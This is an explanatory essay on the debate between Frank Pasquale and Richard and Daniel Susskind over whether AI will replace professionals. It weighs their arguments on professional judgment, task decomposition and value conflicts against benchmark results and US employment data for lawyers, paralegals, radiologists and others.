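# Frank Pasquale and the Susskinds on Whether AI Will Replace the Professions

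## What did the Susskinds forecast, and how did the dispute begin?

In 2015 Richard and Daniel Susskind, a father and son who work in England, published the book *The Future of the Professions*. They forecast that machines, and people with less training who use them, will gradually take over much of the work of doctors, lawyers, teachers, accountants and other experts. The American legal scholar Frank Pasquale attacked the forecast in a review in March 2016 and later wrote a book in defense of human professionals. The two sides disagree about what machines will be able to do, and at least as much about what professionals are for.

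Richard Susskind wrote his Oxford doctorate on artificial intelligence (AI) and law in the 1980s. He then helped build a program for determining when it was too late to bring certain lawsuits. In *What will happen when Artificial Intelligence and the Internet meet the Professions?*, a public lecture at Gresham College in London, Susskind and Susskind (2017) describe it as the first commercial AI system in law. Daniel Susskind is an economist who worked on policy for the British government before turning to the future of work. Pasquale, a law professor at Cornell, wrote *The Black Box Society* (2015), on the secret algorithms that companies use in finance and internet search, and *New Laws of Robotics* (2020), his defense of human expertise.

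A profession is an occupation whose members hold specialist knowledge, largely govern themselves and owe duties to their clients and the public. Medicine and law are the standard examples. Both also depend on licensure, which means that only people approved by the state or a professional body may legally do certain work. An American who wants to practice law, for example, must pass a character and fitness review before getting a license. 2Civility's *The End of (Our) Profession?* summarizes the Susskinds' similar list of features as specialist knowledge, credentials, regulated activities and common values. The Susskinds apply this list loosely, since their book also covers journalists, management consultants and clergy, who generally need no license in Britain and the United States.

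### Why professions exist, and why the Susskinds think they are failing

The Susskinds start from the premise that no one can know everything. Someone with a strange lump under the skin or a threatening letter from the tax office usually doesn't know what to do, so they turn to someone who does. *The Future of the Professions* (Susskind and Susskind, 2018), a paper that condenses the book of the same name, calls what that person offers practical expertise, meaning a combination of knowledge, experience, skill and know-how. In their account, the rest of professional life follows from this need. Trust, status, training and regulation are secondary, because nobody would require them without the gap in knowledge. Pasquale objects mainly to this step.

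The Susskinds then trace how people have kept and shared knowledge, first through memory and speech, then in handwriting, then in print, and now increasingly in digital form. A reviewer for Jotwell, a site where law professors review legal scholarship, regards the link between these stages and the professions as the book's main advance on Richard Susskind's earlier work. While expertise was held in books and by the people who had studied them, it made sense to entrust each field to a trained group. The Susskinds call this arrangement the grand bargain. Society gives professionals exclusive rights over certain work, along with fair pay, independence and respect. In return, professionals keep their knowledge current, train new members, enforce standards, put clients' interests ahead of their own and offer services that people can afford and access.

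The Susskinds believe that the professions no longer keep their side of the bargain, and their 2018 paper makes four complaints. The professions are unaffordable, because most people and institutions cannot pay for first-rate help, or often for any help. They are antiquated, because they share knowledge in old-fashioned ways when workable alternatives exist. They are opaque, partly because the work is hard and partly, the Susskinds suspect, on purpose. And they underperform, in the narrow sense that the best experts are so few that only a lucky minority ever sees one. The Susskinds' 2015 book made the same four complaints and two more, that the professions disempower the people they serve and are open to ethical challenge.

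When society relied on print, it had few ways to spread expertise other than through the professions. The Susskinds argue that the internet and AI provide several. They also argue that a machine can match an expert without thinking like one, and they call the contrary belief the AI fallacy. In the 2017 lecture, they cited the 60 million disputes a year that eBay users settle online without lawyers, 52 million of them without a human mediator. The total is about 40 times the number of civil claims in England and Wales. But few of those users would have hired a lawyer over a missing parcel, so the figure is better evidence that people are getting new help than that lawyers have lost work. Pasquale made much the same point about online legal forms, which often cover tasks that lawyers rarely did or earned little from.

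### Taking a lawsuit apart

The Susskinds break professional work, which professionals tend to think of as indivisible, into tasks and ask who or what could do each one most efficiently. They call this method decomposition. *A Guide to Strategy for Lawyers* (Susskind, 2015), a handbook for the Canadian Bar Association, lists sixteen ways to get a legal task done. They include giving it to paralegals (legal staff who are not qualified lawyers), an outsourcing company, or software, and deciding that it needs no legal attention at all.

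Richard Susskind had earlier divided a lawsuit into nine tasks, a list that Täks, in *Artificial Intelligence & Law*, presents to students. With the options in the Canadian handbook, the work might go out like this:

| Task | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|
| Document review (sorting files for what matters) | Software, an outsourcing company or paralegals |
| Disclosure (giving relevant files to the other side) | A specialist company with search software |
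| Litigation support (databases, courtroom displays) | Technicians |
| Legal research | Software or paralegals for routine points, a lawyer or academic for hard ones |
| Project management | A project manager, perhaps from construction or engineering |
| Strategy, tactics and negotiation | An experienced lawyer |
| Advocacy (arguing in court) | A specialist courtroom lawyer |

The client still pays for expensive lawyers, but mainly for four of nine tasks. Counting tasks can mislead, because those four may decide the case, while document review may take most of the hours.

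Someone also has to put the pieces back together, and Richard Susskind came to think this was harder than he had supposed. In The Practice's *Vertically Integrated Legal Service* (2021), he and the law-firm leader Neville Eisenberg wrote that splitting up legal work is "much easier to talk about than to implement". Few firms knew how to send out parts of a case and reassemble the results, and clients preferred one supplier to be responsible for everything. Even routine work needed a lawyer to catch anomalies and handle questions the instructions did not cover. They made an exception for electronic disclosure, where the searching is a huge and fairly self-contained job. They also described supervising routine document work as a lawyer's job "for now at least", so their concession is about practice in 2021 and does not retract the long-run forecast.

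### Two futures and six models

The Susskinds described two futures for the professions. In the first, technology helps professionals do what they already do. A doctor sees patients by video, an architect designs on a computer, and a tax accountant uses software for harder calculations. Economists say that such technology complements the worker. In the second, technology substitutes for the worker, as systems take over tasks and either run alone or are used by people very different from traditional professionals. The Susskinds expected both futures to develop side by side in the medium term, with substitution dominating in the long run.

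They also describe six new models for producing and sharing expertise, and people still have work to do in most of them. Networked experts are professionals who work through online platforms such as Doctor on Demand instead of a firm or hospital. In the para-professional model, a nurse practitioner with a diagnostic system does work that once required a doctor. Knowledge engineering means building what experts know into a system that anyone can use. Much tax software works this way, and by the Susskinds' count 48 million Americans used online tax preparation software in 2014 instead of a traditional accountant. In communities of experience, people help each other without a professional, as when patients on PatientsLikeMe tell each other which treatments worked.

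The other two models need less human help at the moment of use. Embedded knowledge puts the rule into the object itself. A person playing solitaire with paper cards can cheat by laying a red five on a red six, but on a phone the card goes straight back where it came from. Under the machine-generated model, systems produce and share expertise with no human involvement. The Susskinds call this the most radical of the six and complain that it gets most of the public attention. (Some reviews, such as practicePRO (2016), count seven models, because the book also includes the traditional one.)

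For the medium term, they predicted redeployment rather than mass unemployment. Some tasks would leave the professions and new ones would appear. Their book listed twelve new roles, including data scientist, knowledge engineer and process analyst, and the 2017 paperback added digital security guard. But the Susskinds observed that many professionals do not regard such work as part of their job and few have trained for it, so other people may end up in the new roles.

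Their long-term forecast is harsher. They expect that the tasks in which people have the advantage will not grow enough "to keep most professionals in full employment", in the book's words as 2Civility quotes them. They argue that new tasks will keep appearing, but that machines might be better placed to do those too. Pasquale accused them of the lump of labor fallacy, the error of assuming that there is a fixed amount of work, though he also quoted their denial. The forecast does not make that assumption, because it allows for new tasks. Pasquale also answered that people might just as well be better placed than machines to do them. Logically he is right, so the forecast depends on the expectation that machines will keep improving with no natural stopping point.

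The Jotwell reviewer found the Susskinds "elusive" about timing. practicePRO puts their long run at perhaps two to three decades, which would mean roughly 2035 to 2045.

### Pasquale's review and what followed

Pasquale's review, *Automating the Professions*, appeared in the Los Angeles Review of Books on March 15, 2016. He argues that the Susskinds mistake one part of a professional's role, delivering expertise, for the whole of it. In his view, they therefore overlook that professionals partly govern themselves, and that professionals have this freedom because they must keep settling conflicts of values, such as between prolonging a patient's life and protecting its quality.

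Pasquale, however, opens by saying that the Susskinds believe "nearly all professions are on a path to near-complete automation". The main claim on the book's first pages, which Bates (2016) quotes in *Book review the future of the professions including teaching*, is milder. There the Susskinds predict that machines, either alone or used by people without specialist training, will come to do "many of the tasks" that professionals have kept to themselves. This falls short of nearly all tasks, and it includes work that people would still do with a machine's help, such as a nurse using a diagnostic program. In the 2017 lecture the Susskinds spoke of dismantling "parts of" the traditional professions. They also expect work that calls for creativity, strategic insight or deep expertise to go on needing "craftsmanship", the older way of working, in a passage that Gonsowski quotes in *3 Legal Tech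 Takeaways from Richard Susskind's 'Future of the Professions'*.

Other passages support Pasquale's reading. Infolaw's *The Future of the Professions* quotes the Susskinds as seeing little way to avoid "a steady decline in the need for human professionals" over the long term. The Jotwell reviewer, who thought the Susskinds were on the right track, also understood them to say that technology would one day entirely displace professionals as we have known them. Their bluntest wording came after Pasquale's review, in an October 2016 Harvard Business Review article that the newspaper BusinessMirror also carried. They wrote that "within decades, most professionals will be replaced", but the replacements named in the same sentence are less-expert people and new types of experts as well as high-performing systems.

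So Pasquale is roughly right about how few traditional professionals the Susskinds expect society to need in the end, but wrong to call the result near-complete automation. An argument against leaving decisions to unattended machines does not apply to the nurse with the diagnostic program, but his argument about self-government and duties does, because it covers anyone who does a professional's work without a professional's obligations.

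The Susskinds do not appear to have published a reply to Pasquale by name. Neither the published version of their April 2017 talk to the American Philosophical Society nor the text of the Gresham lecture a month earlier names him. They did engage with another critic, the psychologist Howard Gardner, whom Pasquale quotes with approval. In The Good Project's *Revisiting the Arguments of Richard and Daniel Susskind*, Gardner recalls that they wrote to him barely a week after he published his misgivings, and he and his wife then had them to brunch. He agreed with them that technology can bring expertise to people who could never afford a professional, but he still worried about who would design and own the systems, a danger the Susskinds also acknowledge.

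Pasquale, meanwhile, developed his objections into policy proposals. Brooklyn Law School's *In New Book, Professor Frank Pasquale sets the New Laws of Robotics* (2020) reports his view that AI should complement human professionals, and that governments can bring this about through rules on liability, contracts, reimbursement and licensing.

The Susskinds published an updated edition of their book in July 2022. They added a 48-page preface and changed only the typesetting in the body of the text, according to Werse (2022), in *Book Review*, for the Journal of Technology Education. In the preface they answer common questions from readers, review seven years of developments and the pandemic, and stand by their forecast. They also grant that the professions adopt technology far more slowly than it develops, and that the tools adopted so far have systematized old practices without transforming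 the work. Werse mentions no particular critic among those they answer. In a chapter on objections, the Susskinds discuss the loss of craft, the wish for human contact and the need for empathy, but they published that chapter before Pasquale wrote his review.

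## Can a machine replace professional judgment?

Professionals who doubt that machines will take over their work often say that it requires judgment, the ability to decide what to do in a particular case when facts are uncertain or values conflict. The Susskinds answer that a machine doesn't need judgment if it can serve the purposes people want judgment for. Pasquale thinks they have left out half of those purposes.

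### From chess to skin cancer

The Susskinds begin with their own field, where researchers in the 1980s built legal AI by asking an expert to explain how to solve a problem and then turning the explanation into a program. Richard Susskind's system for legal time limits came from interviews with Phillip Capper, the leading authority on the statute. The method fails when experts can't explain what they do. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, might have offered a few tips, but he would have attributed the rest to intuition and experience. The Susskinds recall that AI researchers mistakenly thought no machine could beat a player like him, because nobody could write the instructions.

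IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. It could consider up to 330 million moves a second, while a great player considers about 100 in a whole turn. It didn't reproduce Kasparov's thinking, so it no longer mattered that he couldn't explain how he chose his moves. The Susskinds drew their idea of the AI fallacy from this.

The Susskinds ask what problem professional judgment solves, and their answer is uncertainty. People consult a professional when their circumstances are unclear, the information is ambiguous or they don't know enough to act. For the Susskinds, then, the useful question is whether a machine can handle uncertainty better than a person, and they think that in many cases it obviously can. Their example is a system that Stanford researchers trained on 129,450 images. It could tell from a photograph whether a skin lesion was cancerous about as accurately as leading dermatologists.

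The Susskinds describe this system as searching past cases for similar ones. It is actually a neural network, which is adjusted using labeled images during training and does not look them up afterward. This mistake does not undermine their argument, because the network still works without a dermatologist explaining how to recognize cancer.

Richard Susskind repeated the argument in 2026, in a new introduction to his 1996 book *The Future of Law*. *Susskind*, a report for the news site Legal Futures (Rose, 2026), quotes him as saying that asking whether AI can make judgments is like asking whether submarines can swim. He argues that judgment is how humans manage uncertainty, and that machines manage it differently, with far more data than one person's experience provides, so "the judgement objection falls away." He expects that by the early 2030s most such systems will need no human supervision,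 and that adding a person will more often make the results worse.

This restatement draws on a distinction from Susskind's 2025 book *How to Think About AI*, which Open Legal Blog Archive's *Why Some People Get AI Wrong* (2025) summarizes. Process-thinkers care about how a system works, and outcome-thinkers care about its results. Susskind's examples are the linguist Noam Chomsky, who sees little value in AI, and the diplomat Henry Kissinger, who praised it highly. Susskind thinks lawyers who appeal to judgment are confusing a process with an outcome.

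The argument refutes the claim that machines can't do experts' work because experts can't explain how they do it. But both of its main examples have an agreed test of success. Checkmate ends a chess game, and a biopsy can show whether a lesion was cancerous.

### Who decides what counts as success?

Much professional work has no such test, which is why Pasquale thinks it involves more than delivering expertise. A lawyer, he wrote in the Los Angeles Review of Books, must fight hard for a client and also be honest with the court. A teacher with a disruptive student has to balance that child's needs against those of the class. Pasquale adds that professionals often have to define a task before anyone can carry it out. He asks, for example, whether 25 or 50 miles is too far for a health insurer to make a patient travel to see a gastroenterologist. Software can measure the distance and estimate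 how many patients will give up, but someone has to decide how much inconvenience is fair.

In *Professional Judgment in an Era of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2019), Pasquale turned these objections into a general theory. His main targets are business writers such as Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, who thought that most doctors, most of the time, simply match symptoms to the best treatment. Pasquale accuses people who want to substitute machines for professionals of two errors he calls reductionism and functionalism.

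Pasquale uses "reductionism" to mean treating a professional's role as a set of behaviors that respond to stimuli and serve a goal fixed in advance. On this view, a profession is a collection of jobs, a job is a collection of tasks, and a task consists of observing, processing information and acting. Functionalism treats each part of society as serving a larger system, much as an organ serves the body. If schools exist to supply the labor market, anything that makes students equally employable can replace a teacher. Pasquale replies that schools also have civic, aesthetic and cultural aims, and that pursuing one aim can mean sacrificing another.

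Both labels fit the Susskinds fairly well. They break work into tasks, and they ask a functionalist's question: "To what problem is judgment the solution?" They might not mind being called functionalists, since they say their view draws partly on functionalist theories of the professions. There is nothing wrong with asking what judgment is for, provided the answer is complete.

Pasquale's best evidence that the answer is incomplete comes from clinical practice guidelines, which advise doctors on how to treat particular conditions. Physician groups began writing them in the 1960s, and Pasquale counts at least five for congestive heart failure alone, in which the heart pumps too weakly. When guidelines became evidence in malpractice suits, doctors who usually worked for the defense wrote broad ones that accepted many kinds of treatment, while those who usually worked for plaintiffs tried to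 set stricter standards. Pasquale can easily imagine drug companies promoting guidelines that favor their products, and insurers promoting ones that favor waiting. He expects honest disagreements to remain even without lawsuits. So an instruction to follow best practice must also specify whose version to follow.

Human doctors also have to choose among the same five guidelines, and a patient may never learn that there was a choice. Software could at least show all five side by side. The example shows that automation does not settle which standard to use, but it is not evidence that doctors choose well.

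Measures of results raise a similar problem. If a hospital rates surgeons by how many patients are alive thirty days after an operation, the surgeons may avoid operating on very sick people. Staff could also keep a dying patient on a ventilator until day 31. Software that maximized thirty-day survival could well recommend the same. This is awkward for outcome-thinkers, who need a result worth measuring, and also for Pasquale, because the surgeons in his example had professional judgment and the measure still distorted their decisions.

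### A patient with heart failure

One of Pasquale's cases, a patient with advanced heart failure and a faulty aortic valve, shows how much a better prediction can settle. Open-heart surgery offers a 10 percent chance of living eleven more months. Without it, the patient will probably die within three months.

On the Susskinds' account, the patient needs help with uncertainty, and much of the uncertainty here is factual. Pasquale doesn't say what happens to the other 90 percent of people who have the surgery. Suppose that patients who refuse it live three months. If the other 90 percent die during the operation, average survival with surgery is only 1.1 months (0.1 × 11), and refusing gives more time. If they live three months, the average rises to 3.8 months (0.1 × 11 + 0.9 × 3), and surgery gives more time. A system with records of thousands of similar patients might find out which assumption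 is closer to the truth. It might also find that this patient's chance of success is really 2 percent or 40 percent, which the family can't discover by talking it over.

Now suppose the prediction is accurate, so the chance really is 10 percent and the other nine in ten patients die during the operation. Someone who wants the most time on average should refuse. Someone whose first grandchild is due in six months has a reason to accept, because surgery offers the only chance of being there. Someone else may care most about spending the remaining weeks at home. All three have the same forecast, and more data about hearts won't show that one of them has the wrong priorities. Pasquale asks when the choice would become obvious, perhaps at a 5 percent chance of nine months or a 2 percent chance of five. He would refuse at those odds but accepts that other patients might not.

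Pasquale overstates the difficulty when he calls the case "computationally intractable", because the arithmetic is easy once someone has said what matters. A program could ask about the grandchild and the wish to be at home, then recommend surgery to one patient and advise another against it. He wrote before chatbots could have that conversation well, but doctors already had guides to help patients take part in decisions about conditions from cancer to back pain, and he cites these guides with approval. His complaint that algorithms pursue a goal they are given applies to a chess program, but much less to one that first asks the patient what the goal should be.

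Such a program works best for patients who already know what they want. Others may find out only by talking to their relatives, a doctor or a rabbi, and Pasquale stresses that such decisions are shared. Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, gives a philosophical reason not to stop at what people say they want. He criticizes an influential approach in AI ethics that aims to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, arguing that ethics also concerns what makes a life go well and what people owe each other. But a machine could discuss those questions with a patient too.

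The case becomes harder if the patient is unconscious and her two adult children disagree. One wants to do whatever their mother would have chosen, and the other thinks it would be cruel to put her through an operation. A program might predict their mother's choice very accurately, but the children are arguing about whether her choice should settle the matter. Someone needs the authority to decide, and that has to come from the law or the family's agreement rather than from a better prediction.

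### How far do the two arguments reach?

The Susskinds could reply that doubt about values is still uncertainty. In their account, clients ask, "in your experience, in your judgment, what should I do?", which covers both how to reach a goal and which goal to pursue. But they credit machines with handling uncertainty well because machines can learn from so many past cases. Past cases of skin lesions come with diagnoses, but no record shows which of the last thousand heart patients chose rightly. A system could learn what those patients chose and whether their families later regretted it, which would be useful but would not settle what the next patient ought to do.

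The Susskinds also describe a program that predicts the decisions of the US Supreme Court as accurately as leading legal scholars, using 200 years of data with up to 240 variables for each case. A lawyer could use it to advise a client, but a justice could not use it to decide a case. A justice has to decide what the law requires, and a forecast of how the justice will vote is not a reason to vote that way.

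Pasquale claims that machines are ill-suited to weighing values and that a person ought to be responsible for the result, but he doesn't always keep these claims apart. He gives little support for the first. His examples show that data alone can't settle a conflict of values, but that is equally true for a doctor. If doctors can still reach sensible decisions by reasoning about principles and listening to patients, the AI fallacy applies again, since a machine might reach equally sensible decisions in a different way. Some of his evidence about what machines could do also dated quickly. In 2016 he pointed out that American regulators had acted against companies whose apps supposedly helped detect skin cancer from photographs. The Stanford researchers published their result the next year, although it didn't show that those apps worked.

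His second claim is stronger, because it would hold even if machines gave excellent advice. Pasquale writes that society marks the importance of these decisions by "insisting that a human be directly responsible for ...". He also thinks no one should lose benefits or go to jail merely because of a computer's output. People in that position need an explanation they can understand and challenge. This is a good reason to have an accountable person, but that person could be a hospital manager or the nurse with the diagnostic program. To show that it should be a doctor, Pasquale needs his argument about professional duties and self-government.

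How often professional work involves such value conflicts also matters, but neither side offers a count. Pasquale says that dilemmas are "legion" and finds them even in minor decisions, such as whether to take a daily low-dose aspirin, which may prevent a heart attack but can also cause stomach bleeding. Howard Gardner, the Susskinds' other critic, finds them in accounting, where an auditor has to decide when to report questionable practices and to whom. Yet many people could weigh the risks of a common drug with the help of a leaflet or a website, so the number of value conflicts is a poor guide to how many professionals society needs.

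Pasquale's better argument is that it is very hard to know in advance which routine appointments will raise difficult questions. If doctors withdraw from routine care, they will miss some of the patients who most need a long conversation. He gives no figures, but the claim can be tested. If a nurse or a program identifies those patients as reliably as a doctor does, a small number of doctors could handle the difficult cases, much as the Susskinds forecast. If not, even rare difficult cases would justify keeping doctors involved in routine care.

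### Tasks that machines perhaps should not do

Near the end of their 2018 paper, the Susskinds ask whether there are tasks that machines ought not to perform even if they can. American courts already use software to help with parole decisions. The Susskinds ask whether people would be comfortable with a machine that passed life sentences or decided to turn off life support. They call for public debate and leave the answer open. Pasquale had already complained that their book reached such questions only at the end, and that they wanted to believe these dilemmas were rare.

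Daniel Susskind later gave this concession more prominence. In *What Will Remain for People to Do?*, he imagines machines that outperform people at every economically useful task and asks what paid work would be left. Part of his answer is "moral limits", tasks in which people believe a human must exercise moral judgment. He distinguishes these from "preference limits", tasks that people simply prefer a human to do. Chess is one of his examples of a preference limit. Computers now play far better than any champion, but human chess seems more popular than ever because spectators care who is playing as well as who wins.

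Deep Blue won at chess without copying the human process, but the later popularity of human chess shows that people may value that process anyway. Where they do, pointing out the AI fallacy doesn't show that a machine can replace the person.

Rose reports that Richard Susskind makes a similar exception for criminal law, but only because society may regard human involvement there as "intrinsically important". Susskind makes no such exception for family law, which he expects systems that can detect and express emotions to handle "differently, but sensitively". Yet a judge who decides which parent a child will live with is also settling a conflict of values, and the parents may care just as much that a person decides. If human involvement can matter for its own sake in criminal law, Susskind needs to explain why family law is different.

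Gardner (2016), in *Is There a Future for the Professions?*, criticized the Susskinds on different grounds, calling their vision "almost entirely an exercise in rational deduction", with too little attention to history and culture. Countries disagree about privacy and criticism of the government, for instance, so a journalism algorithm from Silicon Valley may not suit them all. He also described professionals as people who make "complex technical and ethical decisions under conditions of uncertainty", whereas the Susskinds' account of judgment includes uncertainty but leaves out ethics.

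After the Susskinds visited him, Gardner asked separately whether their predictions would come true and whether anyone should welcome them. He told readers of The Good Project that the Susskinds had made a convincing case for fundamental disruption, though he thought new professions might also emerge. He also asked what would happen when two systems gave opposite advice, and whether there would be a "master" algorithm to consult.

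Gardner returned to the problem in The Good Project's *Artificial Intelligence and the Professions*, where he considered the obvious reply that designers can build ethical judgment into AI and adapt it to each client, and that human professionals often handle such matters badly. He did not try to refute this. He asked that AI systems make their ethical assumptions explicit so that people could debate them publicly, and he preferred "for now" to let human professionals choose among competing systems. He was facing months of medical treatment at the time, and he valued talking with his doctors partly because they were fellow human beings.

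Gardner admitted that his grandchildren might be just as satisfied talking to a machine, so his comfort in human company may not remain an objection. Conflicts between rival systems are a problem whatever people prefer. If two medical programs give the same heart patient opposite advice because one puts more weight on length of life, a third program can settle the disagreement only by applying its own weighting, which someone also has to choose.

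## Has the record since 2015 favored either side?

In 2016 there was little direct evidence about AI and professional work. Pasquale and the Susskinds both relied on estimates of what computers might be able to do, and both quoted the same 2013 study. *The Future of Employment*, by the Oxford researchers Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, estimated how likely computers were to become capable of taking over each of about 700 American occupations, perhaps within a decade or two. The Susskinds cited its 99 percent figure for tax preparers. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Pasquale accused them of cherry-picking, because the same study put the risk for lawyers at under 4 percent and gave low figures for many surgeons, clergy and teachers.

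Neither figure is much use now. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics puts the number of tax preparers at 95,800 in 2025 and projects 100,300 in 2035. This doesn't quite refute Frey and Osborne, who were estimating what computers could do rather than whom employers would keep, but it shows that such estimates are a poor guide to employment. The low figure for lawyers is weak for a different reason. It depended on Frey and Osborne's view of which tasks would be hard for computers, which they formed nine years before ChatGPT.

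Pasquale also cited Dana Remus, a law professor, and Frank Levy, an MIT economist, who had studied how lawyers spend their time. In *Can Robots Be Lawyers?* (2015), they estimated that lawyers' hours would fall by about 13 percent if firms adopted all the new legal technology at once. At a more realistic pace, hours would fall by about 2.5 percent a year for five years. Pasquale called this far milder than the Susskinds' forecast, which is true over five years. But if hours kept falling at that rate for twenty years, which Remus and Levy did not predict, the total drop would be about 40 percent.

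His best evidence about actual jobs came from the economist James Bessen. In *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations* (2016), Bessen observed that software for searching legal documents had grown into a billion-dollar business since the late 1990s. The software did work that paralegals used to do, yet the number of paralegals had risen strongly.

### The lump of labor

Pasquale drew on findings like Bessen's when he accused the Susskinds of the lump of labor fallacy. Suppose a lawsuit involves 10,000 documents and a paralegal can read 50 an hour, so reading them all takes 200 hours. Software that picks out the 2,000 worth reading cuts this to 40 hours, and anyone who assumes a fixed number of lawsuits will conclude that four out of five paralegals are no longer needed. But cheaper searches may make more lawsuits worth bringing, and lawyers may demand more documents in each. If the total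 number of documents grows sevenfold, paralegals will have 280 hours of reading, up from the original 200.

The same example also illustrates the Susskinds' reply that machines may do the new work too. If the next program can also read the 2,000 documents, the program will do the work created by the sevenfold growth, not the paralegal. Pasquale countered that people will be better placed than machines to do new tasks. Bessen's finding can't show who is right, because the software Bessen described left part of the job to people.

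Another reason Pasquale expected plenty of legal work is that disagreement often makes laws complicated. If Americans had agreed on universal health care in 2009, he wrote, the Affordable Care Act could have been a sentence or two making everyone eligible for Medicare, the public insurance program for older people. Instead it became a long compromise, which lawyers and regulators then had to interpret. This is a good argument that demand for legal work will last, but it doesn't show that people will do that work.

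Daniel Susskind has since provided a better argument for that. His 2025 essay *What Will Remain for People to Do?* includes, alongside the moral and preference limits, what he calls general equilibrium limits, which are based on comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour a machine can make 100 diagnoses or hold 10 counseling sessions, while a person can manage one of either. The machine is better at both, but in the time it takes to hold one session it could make ten diagnoses, while the person could make only one. So as long as machines are scarce, it makes sense for the person to do the counseling. Comparative advantage doesn't guarantee good pay, however. Unless clients prefer a human, they won't pay the person more than the price of a session with the machine, which will fall as computing gets cheaper.

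### What the machines can do

Pasquale's doubts about diagnostic software have held up poorly. His example of the skin cancer apps involved the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, which had settled with the sellers of MelApp and Mole Detective and barred them from making health claims without reliable scientific evidence from clinical tests. Pasquale asked why anyone should presume that diagnostic robots were imminent if apps that merely informed patients weren't ready. But the commission had found that two companies lacked evidence for their products, and had not examined how good the best systems were or how fast they were improving.

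In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Nori and colleagues at Microsoft compared AI with doctors on some of medicine's hardest cases, using 304 from the New England Journal of Medicine. For each case, the doctor or AI system started with a short description, then asked questions and ordered tests before giving a diagnosis. Microsoft's system, using a model from OpenAI, was right in up to 85.5 percent of cases. Twenty-one experienced American and British doctors averaged 20 percent on the cases they attempted. The researchers didn't let the doctors consult colleagues, reference books or the internet, as they would in practice, and the journal picks cases for being unusual. The result therefore greatly exaggerates the gap in an ordinary clinic, but a program that solves such cases is far more capable than anything Pasquale expected soon.

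The gap in law was smaller. Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, compared four of them with practicing lawyers on about 200 legal research questions in its *Vals Legal AI Report* of October 2025. The products scored between 74 and 78 percent overall, and the lawyers, who worked without generative AI, scored 69 percent. In an earlier round that February, lawyers did better than the AI products at marking up changes to contracts. Models have improved since both comparisons, so the results probably understate what AI can do now. Neither test involved a client who leaves out an important fact or wants something unwise.

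The Susskinds were closer to right about what AI would be able to do, although one of their reasons has also held up poorly. Pasquale describes them as relying on Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. He answered that nobody could say when the results would come, and that much medical data would need checking, standardizing and linking before software could analyze it well, which would create more work for professionals. Faster chips helped, but much of the progress came from training very large neural networks on huge amounts of ordinary text, using thousands of chips together. The resulting models could reason about a written case long before anyone had cleaned up hospitals' records. Pasquale's point about data still applies to systems that must work from those records.

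Surgery fits Pasquale's expectations better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by about 4 percent for most kinds of surgeon between 2025 and 2035. He borrowed an example from the economist David Autor, who noted that robots fit windshields in car factories but people replace broken ones, because every damaged car is a little different. The Bureau still expects the number of people who install and repair car glass to grow by 5.7 percent over the same period.

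### What has happened to the jobs

None of this has yet led to a visible loss of lawyers or doctors. American legal services employed about 1.237 million people in April 2026, close to a record and 20,800 more than a year earlier (Mehta, 2026, *Legal Jobs by the Numbers So Far in 2026*). Median pay for lawyers rose 5.6 percent, from $151,160 in May 2024 (Bureau of Labor Statistics occupational profile) to $159,670 a year later (updated Bureau figures), compared with about 3 percent for paralegals and for all workers.

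Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) reports that the bureau expects total employment to grow 3.5 percent by 2035.

| Occupation | Jobs in 2025 | Projected jobs in 2035 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers | 863,700 | 904,300 | +4.7% |
| Paralegals | 404,900 | 403,800 | −0.3% |
| Legal secretaries | 157,600 | 149,300 | −5.2% |
| Radiologists | 28,700 | 29,600 | +3.4% |
| Family doctors | 114,300 | 118,000 | +3.3% |
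| Nurse practitioners | 336,300 | 474,100 | +41.0% |
| Accountants and auditors | 1,595,200 | 1,674,600 | +5.0% |
| Journalists | 47,100 | 44,300 | −5.9% |
| Elementary school teachers | 1,419,300 | 1,413,400 | −0.4% |
| Data scientists | 275,600 | 371,000 | +34.6% |

Bessen's point about paralegals held up for another decade. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, found 193,300 paralegals in 2002 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, 2002*), 252,250 in May 2011 (*Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2011*), and 392,880 in May 2025 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). The 2025 figure is about twice the 2002 figure. The definition of the job changed a little over that period, but probably not enough to explain a doubling.

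Growth in paralegal jobs may now be over. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects slightly fewer paralegals in 2035 than in 2025. Its previous projection, in *Paralegals and Legal Assistants*, was also flat, and the bureau gave AI as a reason, since fewer paralegals may be able to do the same work if they can research and draft faster. This is what one would expect from the Susskinds' reply, because newer software can read and summarize the documents that older software found for paralegals to read.

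But the Bureau of Labor Statistics has been wrong about paralegals before. It projected that their number would grow by 8 percent from 279,500 in 2014, according to Athens Tech's *Paralegal Studies*, a college course page. By 2024 there were 376,200, a rise of 35 percent. The bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* explains that it assumes technology will progress much as it has in the past and adjusts for AI only where the evidence is convincing, as it did for legal services. The Susskinds argue that the future won't resemble the past, so these projections are weak evidence against them.

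The evidence on radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans, is harder to read. Pasquale predicted that for every hour software saved them, they might need many more to combine new kinds of data and follow up treatments. From its employer survey, the Bureau of Labor Statistics estimated that there were 31,960 radiologists in May 2023 and 26,770 two years later. The first estimate could easily be off by 3,000 in either direction, and the second has its own error, so the true fall may be much smaller. Their average pay rose by 8 percent over the same two years. The medical website Medscape also found a pay increase in its own survey and attributed it to strong demand for scans, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists earning an average of $571,000, up 9% year over year*. Only about 177 radiologists took part in that survey, but both sets of figures suggest a shortage. If AI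 were making radiologists redundant, their pay would probably be falling.

The row for nurse practitioners favors the Susskinds more than the totals for doctors do. The Susskinds used a nurse practitioner with a diagnostic system as an example of a less specialized worker taking over a doctor's tasks, and the bureau expects this occupation to grow about twelve times as fast as family medicine. The figures don't show how much of that growth depends on software. An aging population needs more care of every kind, and nurse practitioners are cheaper to train and employ than doctors. They are also professionals with their own licenses and duties, so Pasquale could welcome their growth too. Data scientists, one of the Susskinds' twelve new roles, are growing nearly as fast as nurse practitioners.

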